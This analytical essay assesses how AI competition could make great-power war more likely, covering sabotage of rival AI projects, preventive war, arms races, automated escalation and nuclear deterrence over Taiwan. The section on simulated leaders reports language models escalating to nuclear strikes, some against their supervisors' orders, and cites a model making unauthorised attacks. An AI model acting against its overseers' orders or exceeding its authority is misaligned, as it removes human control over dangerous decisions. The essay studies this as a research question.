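In 2025 Dan Hendrycks, director of the Center for AI Safety, joined Eric Schmidt and Alexandr Wang, then head of the data company Scale AI, in proposing to use this danger to keep the peace. They called the idea "mutual assured AI malfunction", after the Cold War's mutual assured destruction. If a state tried to gain sole control of superintelligence, its rivals would sabotage the project. They could start with covert operations to spoil the training of a new model and escalate to physical attacks on data centres. A state that expected sabotage would not make the attempt. The same threat would apply to a project that seemed likely to slip out of its developers' control.

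Hendrycks, Schmidt and Wang think the leading powers are already in this position, because AI projects are fairly easy to sabotage. They also recommend keeping dangerous AI away from terrorists and strengthening their own country's economy and armed forces.

Mazarr doubts that the threat is credible because he thinks neither the United States nor China could hit hundreds of AI-related targets in the other's homeland without using nuclear weapons. This objection depends on how widely each country spreads its AI work. If the most advanced training happens at a few enormous sites, an attacker might need to hit only those. Iran's bombing of Amazon data centres in the United Arab Emirates and Bahrain in March 2026 shows how exposed such buildings can be, although Iran was already at war and its targets were just across the Gulf.

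Covert sabotage is easier to carry out, though it may achieve less. A company can restart a spoiled training run, so the attacker may gain only a delay. Military strikes on nuclear programmes have had the same problem. Israel destroyed Iraq's Osirak reactor in 1981, and Iraq responded by expanding its secret efforts to build a bomb.

In his chapter for Kreps and colleagues, Mueller notes that an attacker who expects to stay hidden is hard to deter with threats of retaliation, although attacks small enough to hide will probably do less damage. Threatening the attacker's own AI projects may not work either, because a state that is losing the race might gladly give up its project to stop a more advanced one.

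There is also no obvious moment to attack. Mazarr expects superintelligence to emerge from many small improvements, unevenly across fields, with no clear threshold for a rival to watch for. A state that attacked too early might stop an ordinary commercial project, while one that attacked too late might face defences that the new AI had already improved. Mazarr and two RAND colleagues warned that the result could be "a hair-trigger balance of AI terror". He adds that the analogy with the Cold War is backwards, because mutual sabotage depends on a standing threat to strike first, whereas nuclear deterrence worked because each side could retaliate after an attack, so neither gained by striking first.

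These objections are stronger against sabotage as a policy than against the fear that a state might try it, because an unworkable plan can still appeal to a frightened government.

### How likely is an attack?

In *The Risks of Preventive Attack in the Race for Advanced Artificial Intelligence*, Burdette and Demelash (2025) examined three scenarios for a preventive war over artificial general intelligence and judged the absolute probability of each to be low. In *Import AI 430*, Clark (2025), a co-founder of Anthropic, draws on the later version, *Evaluating the Risks of Preventive Attack in the Race for Advanced AI*, to describe their framework, which covers how power is expected to shift, how well force would prevent the shift, what force would cost, and whether leaders think conflict with the rival is inevitable.

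They also found that a state would be more likely to attack to preserve its own monopoly on such AI than to stop a rival from getting one. One plausible reason is that a state with a monopoly would already know what the technology could do, and might be better able to attack and to defend itself against retaliation. The greater danger would then come from the leader rather than from the state that had fallen behind. But even a monopoly on a revolutionary weapon need not lead to preventive war. The United States did not start one to preserve its nuclear monopoly between 1945 and 1949.

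Nuclear weapons make it far more dangerous to attack a state that has them. No state has ever started a war with a nuclear-armed rival to stop it from building a new weapon. Katzke and Futerman reply that a small attack might not provoke a nuclear response. That is possible, but the attacker would need an operation big enough to end the danger and small enough to avoid escalation, and it might well not find one.

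Superintelligence might also be less decisive than the argument for preventive war assumes. In *International Security and Artificial General Intelligence*, Weisiger (2025) points out that an enemy can act unpredictably and that even a perfect strategist would sometimes lose. An AI might have found Germany's best available gamble in 1940, but that gamble could still have failed. He also expects rivals to develop countermeasures quickly, as both armies in Ukraine have done against drones. He concludes that preventive war is unlikely unless leaders believe exaggerated claims about AI.

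Exercises at RAND about the arrival of artificial general intelligence provide some evidence that such beliefs affect what officials want to do. *Infinite Potential* (Predd, Chessen and Smith, 2025) reports that participants who thought the technology would give the first country to develop it a lasting advantage favoured a more aggressive response, one that would bypass the US government's usual procedures. An aggressive response need not mean an attack, and no real lives were at stake in the exercises. But skipping the usual procedures would remove a chance for somebody to question the decision.

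Clark discusses the problem that governments need to understand powerful AI to prepare for it, yet the leaders who take it most seriously may also be the most willing to attack a rival's project. Rendall and colleagues noted in October 2026 that policymakers who dismiss superintelligence as science fiction are less likely to start a preventive war, but also less likely to guard against losing control of AI.

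Rendall and colleagues give several reasons to doubt that such a war would happen. Cyberattacks might not stop a project, and it is hard to imagine a government going to war with a nuclear power over apparently harmless research. But they think a government might do so if its rival's AI were visibly improving itself at great speed. They point out that the United States risked nuclear war in 1962 rather than accept Soviet missiles in Cuba. However, President Kennedy chose a blockade over air strikes and settled the crisis partly by secretly agreeing to remove American missiles from Turkey. The crisis shows that leaders may risk a great deal to stop a shift in power but may also look hard for a way to do it without attacking.

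They add that Taiwan makes a large share of the world's advanced chips, so a race for superintelligence would raise tension in a place where war is already possible. Conflict over Taiwan seems a more realistic danger than a sudden strike on data centres in Virginia or Inner Mongolia. A Chinese government that feared American AI might see a blockade or invasion of Taiwan as a way to slow it down, adding to its existing reasons for wanting the island.

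### How much warning would there be?

The likelihood of a preventive attack depends heavily on how quickly AI shifts the balance of power and how early the declining state can foresee the shift. If the shift is slow, the state loses little each year and can bargain, copy the technology or build up other forces. If it is fast and completely hidden, the state learns of it too late to attack. The danger is greatest when the state can foresee a large, sudden shift while it still has time to act.

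Experts disagree about how quickly AI could give a state a military advantage. Mazarr thinks advantages will take years to spread through factories and armed forces. Rendall and colleagues take seriously the possibility of a rapid "intelligence explosion," in which AI improves AI in a self-reinforcing cycle, and suggest that the work of today's coding agents may be its early stages. Both could be right, because software might improve rapidly while armies still took years to turn it into weapons. In that case, a preventive war would make sense only if the new software could do decisive damage by itself, most likely through cyberattacks.

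China would probably learn a good deal about any American leap in AI before it happened. *Crucial Considerations in ASI Deterrence*, from the AI policy think tank IAPS, predicts that Chinese intelligence will follow American projects closely, because their security is unlikely to keep it out. But the paper reports that influential people in China are more sceptical than their American counterparts that today's language models will lead to superintelligence. Chinese leaders could therefore see the progress and not be alarmed by it. They might also expect to use American discoveries better than the United States does, in which case, Mueller suggests, they would rather steal the research than destroy it.

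A military build-up that rivals can partly see may be more dangerous than one that is fully open or fully secret. The political scientists Alexandre Debs and Nuno Monteiro argued in 2014 that a state will usually avoid a build-up that its rivals can clearly see and would fight to stop, so wars happen when the build-up is hard to observe. Some of these wars turn out to be mistakes, as in 2003, when the United States invaded Iraq over weapons programmes that no longer existed. States are especially likely to make this kind of mistake about AI, because satellite images reveal so little about it.

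Better protection would make an attack less attractive regardless of how much warning there was. Frelinger and Mueller (2026), in *The AGI Rideout Strategy for Reducing Strategic Risk and Promoting Stability*, recommend that the United States focus on making its AI industry resilient and countering rivals' AI-enabled forces, rather than trying to win the AI race or slow it down. *Demonstrating Restraint* (2026) proposes reassurance, on the grounds that a rival may hold back if it becomes even somewhat more confident that the United States would not use AI to dominate it.

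Protecting an AI project can make it harder to reassure rivals, who may fear a project that nobody can sabotage more than a vulnerable one. Protection against spies can also conflict with protection against missiles, because secrets are easier to keep in one place but data centres are safer from attack if they are spread out. Katzke and Futerman warn that if a government gathered its most advanced AI work at a single guarded site, the work would be easier to destroy in one strike.

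## Does racing to keep the edge make war more likely?

A government that fears falling behind in AI will usually try to catch up rather than attack. If weakness tempts rivals to risk war, faster adoption should make war less likely. But a rival may see the effort as a threat and arm faster, and hurried adoption could put unreliable weapons close to enemy forces.

### When protection looks like a threat

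Steps that one state takes to protect itself often make others less secure and prompt them to respond. Political scientists call this the security dilemma. *Cooperation Under the Security Dilemma* (Jervis, 1978) gives the example of the British navy before 1914. Britain needed a large fleet to protect its trade, but a fleet that large could also cut off Germany's trade and seize its colonies.

A British army memorandum of 1903 shows how the dilemma leads to a race. In it, W. G. Nicholson considered a railway to Seistan, near the border between Persia and Afghanistan, where Russia might also build one. If both countries built, they would spend a lot of money and be no better off. If only Russia built, Britain would be much worse off, so Nicholson favoured building. Jervis points out that Nicholson never mentioned the possibility that neither side would build.

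Two governments may race even if both would prefer not to. Suppose each values mutual restraint at 4, racing alone at 3, racing together at 2, and holding back while the other races at 1. If *t* is a government's estimate of the chance that its rival will hold back, restraint has an expected value of 4*t* + (1 − *t*) and racing has an expected value of 3*t* + 2(1 − *t*). The government holds back if *t* is more than one-half. If it thinks falling behind would be a disaster, valued at −5 instead of 1, it holds back only if *t* is more than seven-eighths. Dire warnings about losing the edge can therefore be enough to start a race.

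In this example, each government would give up a lead if it could be sure its rival would do the same. A government that prefers a lead to mutual restraint will race even if it fully trusts its rival to show restraint. The Pentagon says it aims to extend its lead in military AI, which suggests that it may have this preference.

### Does weakness or fear cause the war?

*War and Misperception* (Jervis, 1988) contrasts two models of how misjudgement leads to war. In the deterrence model, or World War II model, an aggressor underestimates its opponents' willingness to fight, and the opponents' concessions may encourage this mistake. In the spiral model, based on World War I, each side exaggerates the other's hostility. Both rely on threats and neglect conciliation until a dispute they could have settled becomes a war. Firmness prevents war in the deterrence model but can cause it in the spiral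 model.

An arms build-up may make a peaceful rival hostile. People who favour arming often assume that too much is safer than too little. Richard Perle, a former US assistant secretary of defense, ignored this risk when he argued that a build-up would be necessary if the Soviet Union was aggressive and would merely waste money if it wasn't. In 1950, when American troops were approaching China's border with Korea, Secretary of State Dean Acheson thought China would understand that they were no threat. China entered the war, and American leaders took this as proof of its unremitting hostility.

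Growing tension doesn't show which model is right. The United States and Japan became steadily more hostile in the 1930s, but Jervis thinks their threats mostly revealed an existing conflict, because Japan would not give up dominating China and the United States would not accept that domination. A rival's response to restraint, or what its leaders say in private, would be better evidence. The historian Robert Seton-Watson argued that the British government greatly exaggerated Russian ambitions in the 1870s, and that the tsar's telegrams to his ambassador in London would have reassured even the government's most suspicious members.

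MIT OpenCourseWare's course notes *The "Spiral Model" vs. the "Deterrence Model"* suggest asking whether the rival is an aggressor, whether its claims are legitimate, how strong it is, and whether a concession would help it to take more. The rival's own view of its claims also matters, because a state that sincerely believes its claim is just is less likely to take a concession as weakness. For Taiwan, these tests conflict. Chinese leaders consider their claim legitimate, which makes threats riskier. But China is strong, and Taiwan would give it chip factories and ports on the open Pacific, which makes concessions riskier.

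There is some evidence of a spiral in AI, in which American breakthroughs alarm China, China innovates faster, and its progress then alarms the United States. In a talk summarised in *AI's Impact on China's Security Strategy and Asian Regional Security* (Seow, 2026), Jinghan Zeng of City University of Hong Kong said that Chinese concern about military AI grew after Washington announced the third offset strategy in 2014, and again in 2016, when the program AlphaGo beat the Go champion Lee Sedol. The spiral plausibly explains the pace of AI adoption, but it doesn't explain the dispute over Taiwan, which is decades older, or China's missile build-up, which began in the 1990s.

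### Can a state arm without frightening others?

Jervis argues that the security dilemma depends on the offence-defence balance and on whether defensive forces look different from offensive ones.

| | Offence has the advantage | Defence has the advantage |
|---|---|---|
| Defensive forces look like offensive ones | Very dangerous, because states can protect themselves only by threatening others | Arming alarms rivals, but they can respond cheaply |
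| Defensive forces look different | States can arm without alarming others, but aggression may still succeed | Very safe, because states can protect themselves and aggressors reveal their plans |

The offence-defence balance affects how strongly each side has to respond to the other's build-up. Suppose one state spends an extra $100 billion on its forces, and its rival needs only $50 billion to restore its own security. If each later response is also half the last, total extra spending approaches $200 billion and the race dies out. If each response instead has to be 20 per cent larger than the last, extra spending per round rises from $100 billion to $120 billion, then $144 billion, and keeps growing without limit. In the formal model of *The Offense-Defense Balance and The Costs of Anarchy* (2024), moving from an extreme defensive advantage to an extreme offensive one changes the only possible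 outcome from peace to war.

AI does badly on the other condition. Software that finds ships can help to sink an invasion fleet or to attack a port, and an outsider can't tell which use its owner intends. Even weapons that look defensive may support an attack, as Egypt's anti-aircraft missiles did when its army crossed the Suez Canal in 1973. If AI mostly helps the defenders of Taiwan, the competition belongs in the top right of the table, where rivals can avoid the worst of the dilemma, but cyberattacks and opening missile strikes push the competition towards the top left.

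American commitments to defend other countries make the problem worse. A state that only wants to protect its own territory can rely mostly on defensive forces, but one that has promised to help others may need to strike the attacker's homeland or retake lost ground. Jervis observes that such states often have to behave like aggressors. Chinese planners could therefore reasonably fear American long-range missiles and targeting software even if the United States wanted only to preserve the status quo.

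### Do arms races lead to war?

In 1979 the political scientist Michael Wallace published what looked like striking evidence that arms races make war more likely. He studied 99 serious disputes between major powers and multiplied the two sides' rates of military growth before each one, which gave a high score when both were arming quickly. Diehl (1983), in *Arms Races and Escalation*, criticised Wallace's index and choice of cases, then tried to replicate the result with major-power disputes from 1816 to 1970.

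| | Disputes that became wars after an arms race | Disputes that became wars without one |
|---|---|---|
| Wallace | 23 of 28 (82%) | 3 of 71 (4%) |
| Diehl | 3 of 13 (23%) | 9 of 73 (12%) |

Chance alone would produce a gap at least as large as Diehl's about 30 per cent of the time. Wallace had counted the world wars as many separate conflicts between pairs of states, so a few wars supplied many of his cases. His index also gave the same score to two states that each raised military spending by 10 per cent a year as to a pair that raised it by 25 and 4 per cent, although the second pair was hardly racing.

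Susan Sample tried to settle the argument in *Arms Races and Dispute Escalation* (1997) by testing several definitions of an arms race on several lists of disputes. She found a positive, statistically significant link between arms races and war in every combination, and removing the disputed cases from the world wars made little difference. *Reconfiguring the Arms Race-War Debate* (Crescenzi and Diehl, 1998) replied that researchers still had to establish whether the link was direct, indirect or spurious.

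Even if arms races had no effect on war, the two could be correlated, because rivalry leads states both to arm and to fight.

| | Pairs of states | Wars | Share that go to war |
|---|---|---|---|
| Bitter rivals in an arms race | 80 | 24 | 30% |
| Bitter rivals not in one | 20 | 6 | 30% |
| Mild rivals in an arms race | 20 | 1 | 5% |
| Mild rivals not in one | 80 | 4 | 5% |
| All pairs in an arms race | 100 | 25 | 25% |
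| All pairs not in one | 100 | 10 | 10% |

Pairs of states in an arms race go to war two and a half times as often as other pairs, simply because most of them are bitter rivals. This gap is larger than the one Diehl found.

Like the research on deterrence, these studies begin with disputes, so they miss any that arming prevented. On Diehl's figures, an arms race would leave the overall risk of war unchanged if it prevented nearly half of all disputes. In 2005 Douglas Gibler, Toby Rider and Marc Hutchison partly addressed both problems by comparing rival states with one another, including those not in a dispute. Rivals in an arms race still had more disputes and more wars. Arming may not explain all of the difference, because some rivalries are more bitter than others and governments that expect a war have good reason to arm for it. Arms races probably add to the risk of war, but nobody has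 a reliable estimate of how much.

### Is military AI an arms race?

CNAS analyst Paul Scharre argued in *Debunking the AI Arms Race Theory* (2021) that military competition in AI isn't an arms race by the usual measure. Wallace considered annual military spending growth of 4 to 5 per cent after inflation normal, and put growth in an arms race at above 10 per cent. Bloomberg Government found about $5 billion of AI research and development in the 2020 US defence budget, or 0.7 per cent of the total. In an October 2025 interview with Luisa Rodriguez, Scharre put AI's share at roughly 1 per cent and called the contest an "adoption competition".

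The Pentagon's request for 2026 included $13.4 billion for autonomy and autonomous systems, about 1.4 per cent of a total of some $960 billion. This category includes drones as well as software, so it isn't strictly comparable with the 2020 figure. If the two figures were comparable, spending would have grown by about 18 per cent a year. Wallace's test applies to the whole budget, which grew by only about 5 per cent a year over the same period, before adjusting for inflation.

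China's military spending grew by about 11 per cent a year in real terms between 1996 and 2015, which comes closer to meeting Wallace's test. But the test requires both sides' spending to grow abnormally fast at the same time, and US spending did not grow that fast.

*AI and Arms Races*, from the Washington think tank CEPA, adds that the leading AI companies pursue profit and don't build weapons. That distinction has become less clear since American forces used a commercial model to choose targets in Iran. Scharre's point about spending still holds, but it is less reassuring because software is cheap compared with ships, so two countries could greatly change how they fight without an unusual rise in military spending.

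Scharre worries more about speed than money. He thinks "security dilemma" describes the competition better than "arms race", and that talk of a race may encourage armed forces to cut corners on testing. His example is the V-22 Osprey, an aircraft that takes off like a helicopter. Under schedule pressure, its developers ran only 33 of 103 planned tests of a dangerous airflow problem. In April 2000, that problem caused a crash that killed 19 people.

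The pressure on testing has since grown. Kane and Chaudhry (2026), in *AI and the Risks of Tearing Down an Old System*, report that a new Pentagon board can waive testing rules that are not set by law. A presidential memorandum of June 2026 called for reliable and controllable AI but neither named an office responsible for ensuring it nor funded the work. Kane and Chaudhry agree with Steckler that weak testing could slow adoption by reducing soldiers' trust.

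### Escalation that nobody chose

Competition over speed could also cause a crisis without any leader deciding to start one. Robert Work, the former deputy defence secretary, asked how the United States should respond if its competitors' machines made faster but worse decisions. Armed forces that want people in charge might still automate more decisions because they expect their opponents to do so.

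Warships have had automatic modes for shooting down incoming missiles since at least the 1980s. Scharre imagines this kind of automation extending over decades to thousands of drones along a whole front. Suppose a Chinese drone turns sharply towards an American ship because of a navigation error. The ship's software classifies it as an attack and fires, and nearby Chinese drones fire back. Software on each side then recommends strikes on the radars and launchers that seem to be directing the other side's attack. By the time either president hears of the incident, people are dead and each side has evidence that the other attacked first.

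Scharre calls the extreme case a "flash war", after the flash crashes in which automated trading suddenly drives share prices up or down. Stock exchanges now have circuit breakers that halt trading when prices move too quickly, but there is no regulator that could impose a similar pause on a battle.

More accurate machines might reduce this danger even with less human supervision, but their accuracy would have to improve a great deal to make up for the loss of human checks. To take invented numbers, suppose rival forces have 1,000 close encounters a year, one in 1,000 produces a false alarm, and people stop 99 per cent of false alarms from becoming a serious clash. The forces can then expect one serious clash a century. If automation leaves people time to stop only 80 per cent, they can expect one every five years. If better software also makes false alarms ten times rarer, they can expect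 one every 50 years, which is still twice the original rate.

An accidental clash doesn't begin with leaders deciding whether to go to war, so a stronger defence would not necessarily prevent it. But leaders still have to decide how to respond. In April 2001 a Chinese fighter collided with an American surveillance aircraft near the island of Hainan, and the Chinese pilot died. China detained the 24 American crew, but both governments had time to resolve the dispute peacefully. China released the crew after 11 days, once the United States had sent a letter expressing regret.

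Automation would give leaders less time to decide. In *Non-Great-Power Conflict and AI Risk*, Kempkey, Boddy and Ge-Wang (2026) argue that Cold War proxy conflicts did not escalate into great-power war partly because the great powers could communicate directly and their leaders had hours to decide. They think AI is likely to weaken these protections, but they don't estimate by how much. An accidental clash can also make deliberate war more attractive. Jervis notes that backing down becomes harder once a government has committed its prestige or lost lives, so peace may look worse after a clash than it did before.

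### What happens when AI models play the leaders?

Fujimoto and Benz (2026), in *AI Researchers Must Help Lead Arms Control to Mitigate Military AI Risks*, describe two more sets of simulations in which language models ran countries. In 2024 Juan-Pablo Rivera and colleagues gave five models the roles of military and foreign-policy decision-makers. Their options ranged from trade talks to nuclear attack, and another model described the consequences. All five escalated to some degree, sometimes suddenly. They chose peaceful actions more often than violent ones, but most occasionally chose violent or nuclear escalation.

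In 2025 Xu and colleagues reported similar behaviour in 12 newer models. Stronger reasoning did not prevent it, and some models launched simulated nuclear strikes against their supervisors' orders.

These simulations are a reason not to let such models control weapons unsupervised, but they are weak evidence about the chance of war. Armed forces mostly use language models to analyse information and suggest options, which commanders can reject. The results may also depend on how researchers describe the situation, and a model may treat a simulated war as fiction. All the models tested are now out of date. Newer ones may behave better, but that is not a safe assumption, because the AI Security Institute found that GPT-6 Astra carried out more unauthorised attacks than its predecessors.

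### Keeping deterrence without the spiral

Jervis recommends policies that will not fail disastrously if a government has misjudged its rival. For Taiwan, that would mean forces strong enough to stop China if it is ambitious, but of a type that would not frighten it into attacking if it is cautious.

Short-range autonomous weapons come close to this. A sea mine or an explosive boat with a range of 100 kilometres can threaten an invasion fleet but can't cross the strait to attack a Chinese port. Chinese analysts can't inspect the boat's software, but they can estimate how much fuel it holds. Small launchers hidden around the island may also survive a first strike, so their crews have less reason to fire early in a crisis. Longer-range weapons would add to deterrence but look more threatening.

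These weapons would not satisfy China. Montgomery (2006) argues in *Breaking out of the Security Dilemma* that when defence has the advantage, all states tend to buy defensive weapons, so a state has to make large concessions to prove that its motives are benign. Even clear proof that Taiwan would never attack would not end the dispute, because Beijing objects to the island's separate status. Credible American promises not to support formal independence would do more to make peace acceptable to Beijing, unless Chinese leaders have already decided that they can't wait for unification.

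Human control is harder to arrange. In November 2024 Presidents Biden and Xi agreed that people should keep control of decisions to use nuclear weapons, but their agreement did not cover conventional weapons. Requiring a person to approve every shot would cripple drones that have to work through jamming. A more practical rule would let machines defend a ship or attack an invasion fleet within a set area, but require senior approval for any strike on mainland China. China could not verify this rule, because it would be set out in software and orders that the United States kept secret. The rule would still help American leaders keep control of their own forces.

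Governments can improve their own testing without an agreement. Scharre recommends spending more on it and, where secrecy allows, being open about the process, which might persuade rivals that the systems are under control. Better testing is the easiest measure to defend because a weapon that fails in battle gives no military advantage.

Negotiated limits on military AI look unlikely for now. Fujimoto and Benz report that inspectors enforcing a Cold War missile treaty used neutron measurements to distinguish a banned Soviet missile from a permitted one that looked identical. Nobody has a comparable test for software. Seow reports that China prefers non-binding arrangements, partly because it fears that binding rules would hold back its military AI in its rivalry with the United States. China's defence ministry is reluctant to discuss limits on military AI, while its foreign ministry wants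 China to look like a responsible power.

Talks about conduct have better prospects because each side can see whether the other's ships and drones follow the rules. In 1972 the United States and the Soviet Union signed an agreement on preventing incidents at sea, which set rules for how their warships should behave near each other. A similar agreement could set minimum distances for uncrewed vessels and aircraft and create a direct line for reporting malfunctions. A government might use the line to pass off a deliberate attack as a malfunction, but the report would still give the other side's leaders another explanation to consider before they retaliated.

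### The case against restraint

People who want faster adoption reply that one-sided restraint would cause the war it is meant to prevent. If the United States slowed down and China didn't, Chinese leaders might believe they could win quickly. Lawfare, a website on national security law, reports a similar warning about AI in general from Vice President Vance, who said that pausing development to focus on safety could leave Americans "enslaved to P.R.C.-mediated A.I."

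The 1930s give this argument some support. Britain and France expected defence to dominate the next war and thought a relaxed, unthreatening military posture was safe. Jervis believes this could have left everyone feeling secure if Germany had been content with the status quo. Germany wasn't, and it looked for a way to break through their defences.

The secrecy of military AI strengthens the advocates' case. If the United States quietly delayed a useful targeting system, China would probably not notice or would suspect a trick, so the delay would weaken Taiwan's defence without reassuring China.

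This is a good argument against a broad American slowdown, but it doesn't justify rejecting careful testing, limits on automatic strikes against mainland China, or rules for encounters at sea. These measures would reduce fighting power only slightly, and some would increase it. The advocates also tend to assume that China is mainly an opportunist that only strength can restrain. If Chinese leaders are more afraid than confident, a faster American build-up without reassurance could make them less willing to wait.

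## Do nuclear weapons make the conventional balance matter less?

The United States and China could each destroy the other's largest cities with nuclear weapons, even while losing a conventional war. Many scholars therefore doubt that a lost conventional edge would tempt either country to fight the other. If they are right, the United States could lose influence by adopting AI slowly, but this would add little to the risk of a great-power war.

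### The nuclear revolution

The objection that nuclear weapons make the conventional balance matter less comes from the theory of the nuclear revolution. Thomas Schelling, an American strategist, pointed out in the 1960s that a state with nuclear weapons can devastate an enemy's population without defeating its army first. To rely on this threat, the state needs a secure second strike, meaning that enough of its weapons would survive a surprise attack for it to launch a devastating retaliation. A state with a secure second strike is extremely dangerous to invade, even if its conventional forces are weak.

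Fearon applies the theory to advanced AI in his chapter of the Kreps and colleagues collection. His example is North Korea, which has a tiny economy and 7 per cent as many people as the United States. Before nuclear weapons, such a state would have been almost helpless against a determined great power unless it was allied with another. North Korea can now deter an invasion by itself, and the United States has not forced it to give up its nuclear programme despite a huge advantage in weapons of every kind. Nuclear weapons may not be the only reason, since North Korea could also do terrible damage to Seoul with conventional missiles.

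Fearon compares conventional war to a wrestling match, which the stronger side can win even if it cares less about the result. A crisis between nuclear powers is more like an auction, in which each side bids by accepting a higher risk of nuclear war. A weaker state can outbid a stronger one if it cares more about what is at stake.

### Why Fearon expects nuclear deterrence to survive AI

AI could undo the nuclear revolution only if it let a state destroy nearly all of an enemy's nuclear weapons at once, or stop nearly all of those fired in return. Fearon doubts that even superintelligence could do either. An attacker would have to hit submarines, truck-mounted launchers, bombers and buried weapons at almost the same moment. The operation would involve thousands of uncertain steps, and nobody could test it beforehand, so no computer could reliably estimate its chance of success.

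Arithmetic supports him. Suppose an enemy has 100 hidden targets, and the attacker has a 99 per cent chance of destroying each one. If the outcomes are independent, the attacker has only a 37 per cent chance of destroying them all. To raise that to 95 per cent, it would need a 99.95 per cent chance against each target. But the outcomes might not be independent, because a single flaw in the enemy's command network could disable many weapons together. This is one reason to worry more about cyberattacks than about better sensors.

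A threatened state could also take countermeasures, many of which don't require AI as good as the attacker's. It could build decoys, disconnect its command systems more thoroughly from outside networks, and choose routes at random so that no computer could predict them. If submarines became easy to find in the oceans, the United States could put missile submarines in Lake Superior, and Russia could put them in Lake Baikal. A state facing near-perfect missile defences could smuggle in small nuclear devices or use underwater drones. Russia is already developing Poseidon, a long-range nuclear-powered torpedo, apparently in part because of American missile defences.

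Fearon accepts that AI might weaken today's nuclear forces and that the race to restore them could be dangerous. His argument also applies much less well to Taiwan, which has no nuclear weapons, than to China and the United States. He thinks early users of advanced AI might be able to seize territory that is not vital to a nuclear opponent. One of his examples is a Chinese attack on Taiwan in which better targeting helps disable American forces at the start.

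### Why nuclear powers still need armies

The main reply to the nuclear revolution argument is the stability-instability paradox, which BASIC, a British security think tank, associates with the strategist Glenn Snyder. If two states trust their nuclear weapons to prevent an all-out war, either may feel safe enough to start a limited one. The conventional balance would matter a great deal in that war.

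The paradox assumes leaders are confident that a small war will stay small, while Fearon's auction assumes they worry that it won't and that each side tries to exploit the other's worry. Both could be true of the same crisis if one government was more confident than the other.

Nuclear threats are also hard to believe when a state makes them on behalf of somebody else. An American president who used nuclear weapons to save Taiwan would risk American cities. In the 1990s a Chinese general reportedly told a former US official that Americans cared more about Los Angeles than about Taipei. After the Eisenhower years, the nuclear powers gradually came to see nuclear weapons mainly as a way to deter others from using theirs, according to NDU Press (2025), the publisher of the US National Defense University. Conventional forces would then be largely responsible for preventing conventional attacks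 on allies.

Mueller observes that the newer nuclear states of Israel, India, Pakistan and North Korea worked hard to acquire nuclear weapons, yet none has relied on them as heavily as the United States did in the 1950s. These countries have other uses for their armies, but India and Pakistan clearly maintain large conventional forces partly to fight each other.

### Kargil and May 2025

India and Pakistan have also fought each other since both tested nuclear weapons in 1998. In early 1999 Pakistani soldiers secretly crossed the line that divides Kashmir and occupied mountain positions near Kargil. India spent about two months retaking them but did not send its army or air force across the line. Pakistan withdrew its remaining troops under American pressure.

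Scholars disagree about why India held back. *Nuclear Stability in South Asia* argues that nuclear weapons were critical in preventing full-scale war in 1999 and in the 2001–02 crisis. Others think India stayed on its own side because it could win there and because its restraint earned foreign support. On either view, nuclear weapons did not stop Pakistan from starting the war. Tellis, Fair and Medby, who studied Kargil for RAND using mostly Indian and Pakistani sources, concluded that nuclear weapons might do little to reduce the two countries' rivalry.

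The fighting between India and Pakistan in May 2025 was larger in some ways. On 22 April, gunmen killed 26 people in Indian-controlled Kashmir. India blamed Pakistan, which denied involvement, and launched strikes on 7 May. Stimson Center's *Four Days in May* calls the four-day conflict the most serious military crisis between the two countries in decades, but warns that reliable information is scarce. Pearls and Irritations' *India–Pakistan conflict tests the limits of nuclear deterrence* notes that both countries fired missiles and drones at military sites in each other's heartland, the first such attacks there since their 1971 war. Nautilus Institute's *Escalation Dynamics Under the Nuclear Shadow* reports that India's response to terrorism grew more intense with each crisis from 2016 to 2025.

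Both cases show that nuclear powers will fight limited wars, but they also suggest that a large conventional advantage is less useful than it would be without nuclear weapons. India has much bigger armed forces than Pakistan but didn't seek a decisive victory in either case. Its conventional strength still mattered at Kargil, where India defeated Pakistan's attempted fait accompli by retaking mountains, which it could not have done with a nuclear threat.

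*India & Pakistan's Unstable Peace* (2005) gives a reason not to apply these cases directly to Taiwan. It argues that the paradox doesn't really explain the continuing violence in South Asia. Pakistan is weaker and wants to change the status quo, so the danger of nuclear escalation helps it by discouraging a full Indian response. China, by contrast, would have the larger forces near Taiwan and would want any war to stay conventional, so in this respect it resembles the Soviet Union in Cold War Europe more than Pakistan.

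A war over Taiwan would also be far larger than the India-Pakistan conflicts at Kargil and in May 2025, as the losses in CSIS's wargame suggest. No two nuclear powers have ever fought a war that big, so those conflicts can't show whether a war over Taiwan would stay conventional.

### What would Beijing have to believe?

Before attacking Taiwan, Chinese leaders would have to believe either that the United States would stay out or that it would accept defeat without using nuclear weapons. The war in Ukraine may encourage the first belief. Russia has nuclear weapons and Ukraine does not, and President Biden ruled out sending American troops. According to *Emerging Technologies and the Future of Strategic Stability*, his administration seriously feared in the autumn of 2022 that Russia would use battlefield nuclear weapons, and Russian threats made the administration more careful about which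 weapons it sent to Ukraine.

But Biden also said several times that American forces would defend Taiwan, which he never said about Ukraine. And bombing American bases in Japan at the start of the war would improve China's chance of conquering Taiwan quickly but almost guarantee that the United States would fight.

An example with invented numbers shows how nuclear danger and the conventional balance combine. Suppose American leaders value a successful defence of Taiwan at 20, expect conventional losses of 5, and count a nuclear war as a loss of 1,000. Let *d* be the chance that the defence succeeds and *n* the chance that fighting leads to nuclear war. They will fight if

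20*d* − 5 − 1,000*n* > 0

| Chance that fighting leads to nuclear war | Chance of a successful defence needed before the United States will fight |
|---|---|
| 0 | More than 25% |
| 0.5% | More than 50% |
| 1% | More than 75% |
| 2% | It will not fight, however good its chances |

A fall in the chance of success from 80 to 60 per cent would keep the United States out if there were also a 1 per cent chance of nuclear war, but not if there were no nuclear danger. A moderate nuclear danger can therefore make the American decision depend more on the conventional balance, while a high one makes the balance irrelevant.

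Chinese leaders considering an attack on Taiwan have to estimate whether the United States would fight. Suppose they value taking Taiwan without American intervention at 60, a war with the United States at −60, and peace at 0. If they think the United States is 65 per cent likely to fight, attacking has an expected value of −18. Now suppose American forces fall behind, so that Chinese leaders value a war with the United States at −40 instead. The expected value of attacking is still negative, at −5. If they also come to think the United States is only 55 per cent likely to fight, it rises to +5. The lower likelihood would not be enough by itself, because if they still valued a war at −60, the expected value would be −6.

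Losing the conventional edge could plausibly cause both changes, but the effect on China's estimate of American resolve is probably modest. That estimate also depends on who is president, what that president has promised, and how much the United States seems to care about Taiwan and its allies in Asia. History suggests that clear commitments matter at least as much as local forces.

### Could AI weaken the restraint itself?

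This assumes that both sides can still retaliate. Hendrycks, Schmidt and Wang warn in *Superintelligence Strategy* (2025) that AI might reveal the positions of submarines and mobile launchers, or enable a missile shield that removes an enemy's ability to strike back.

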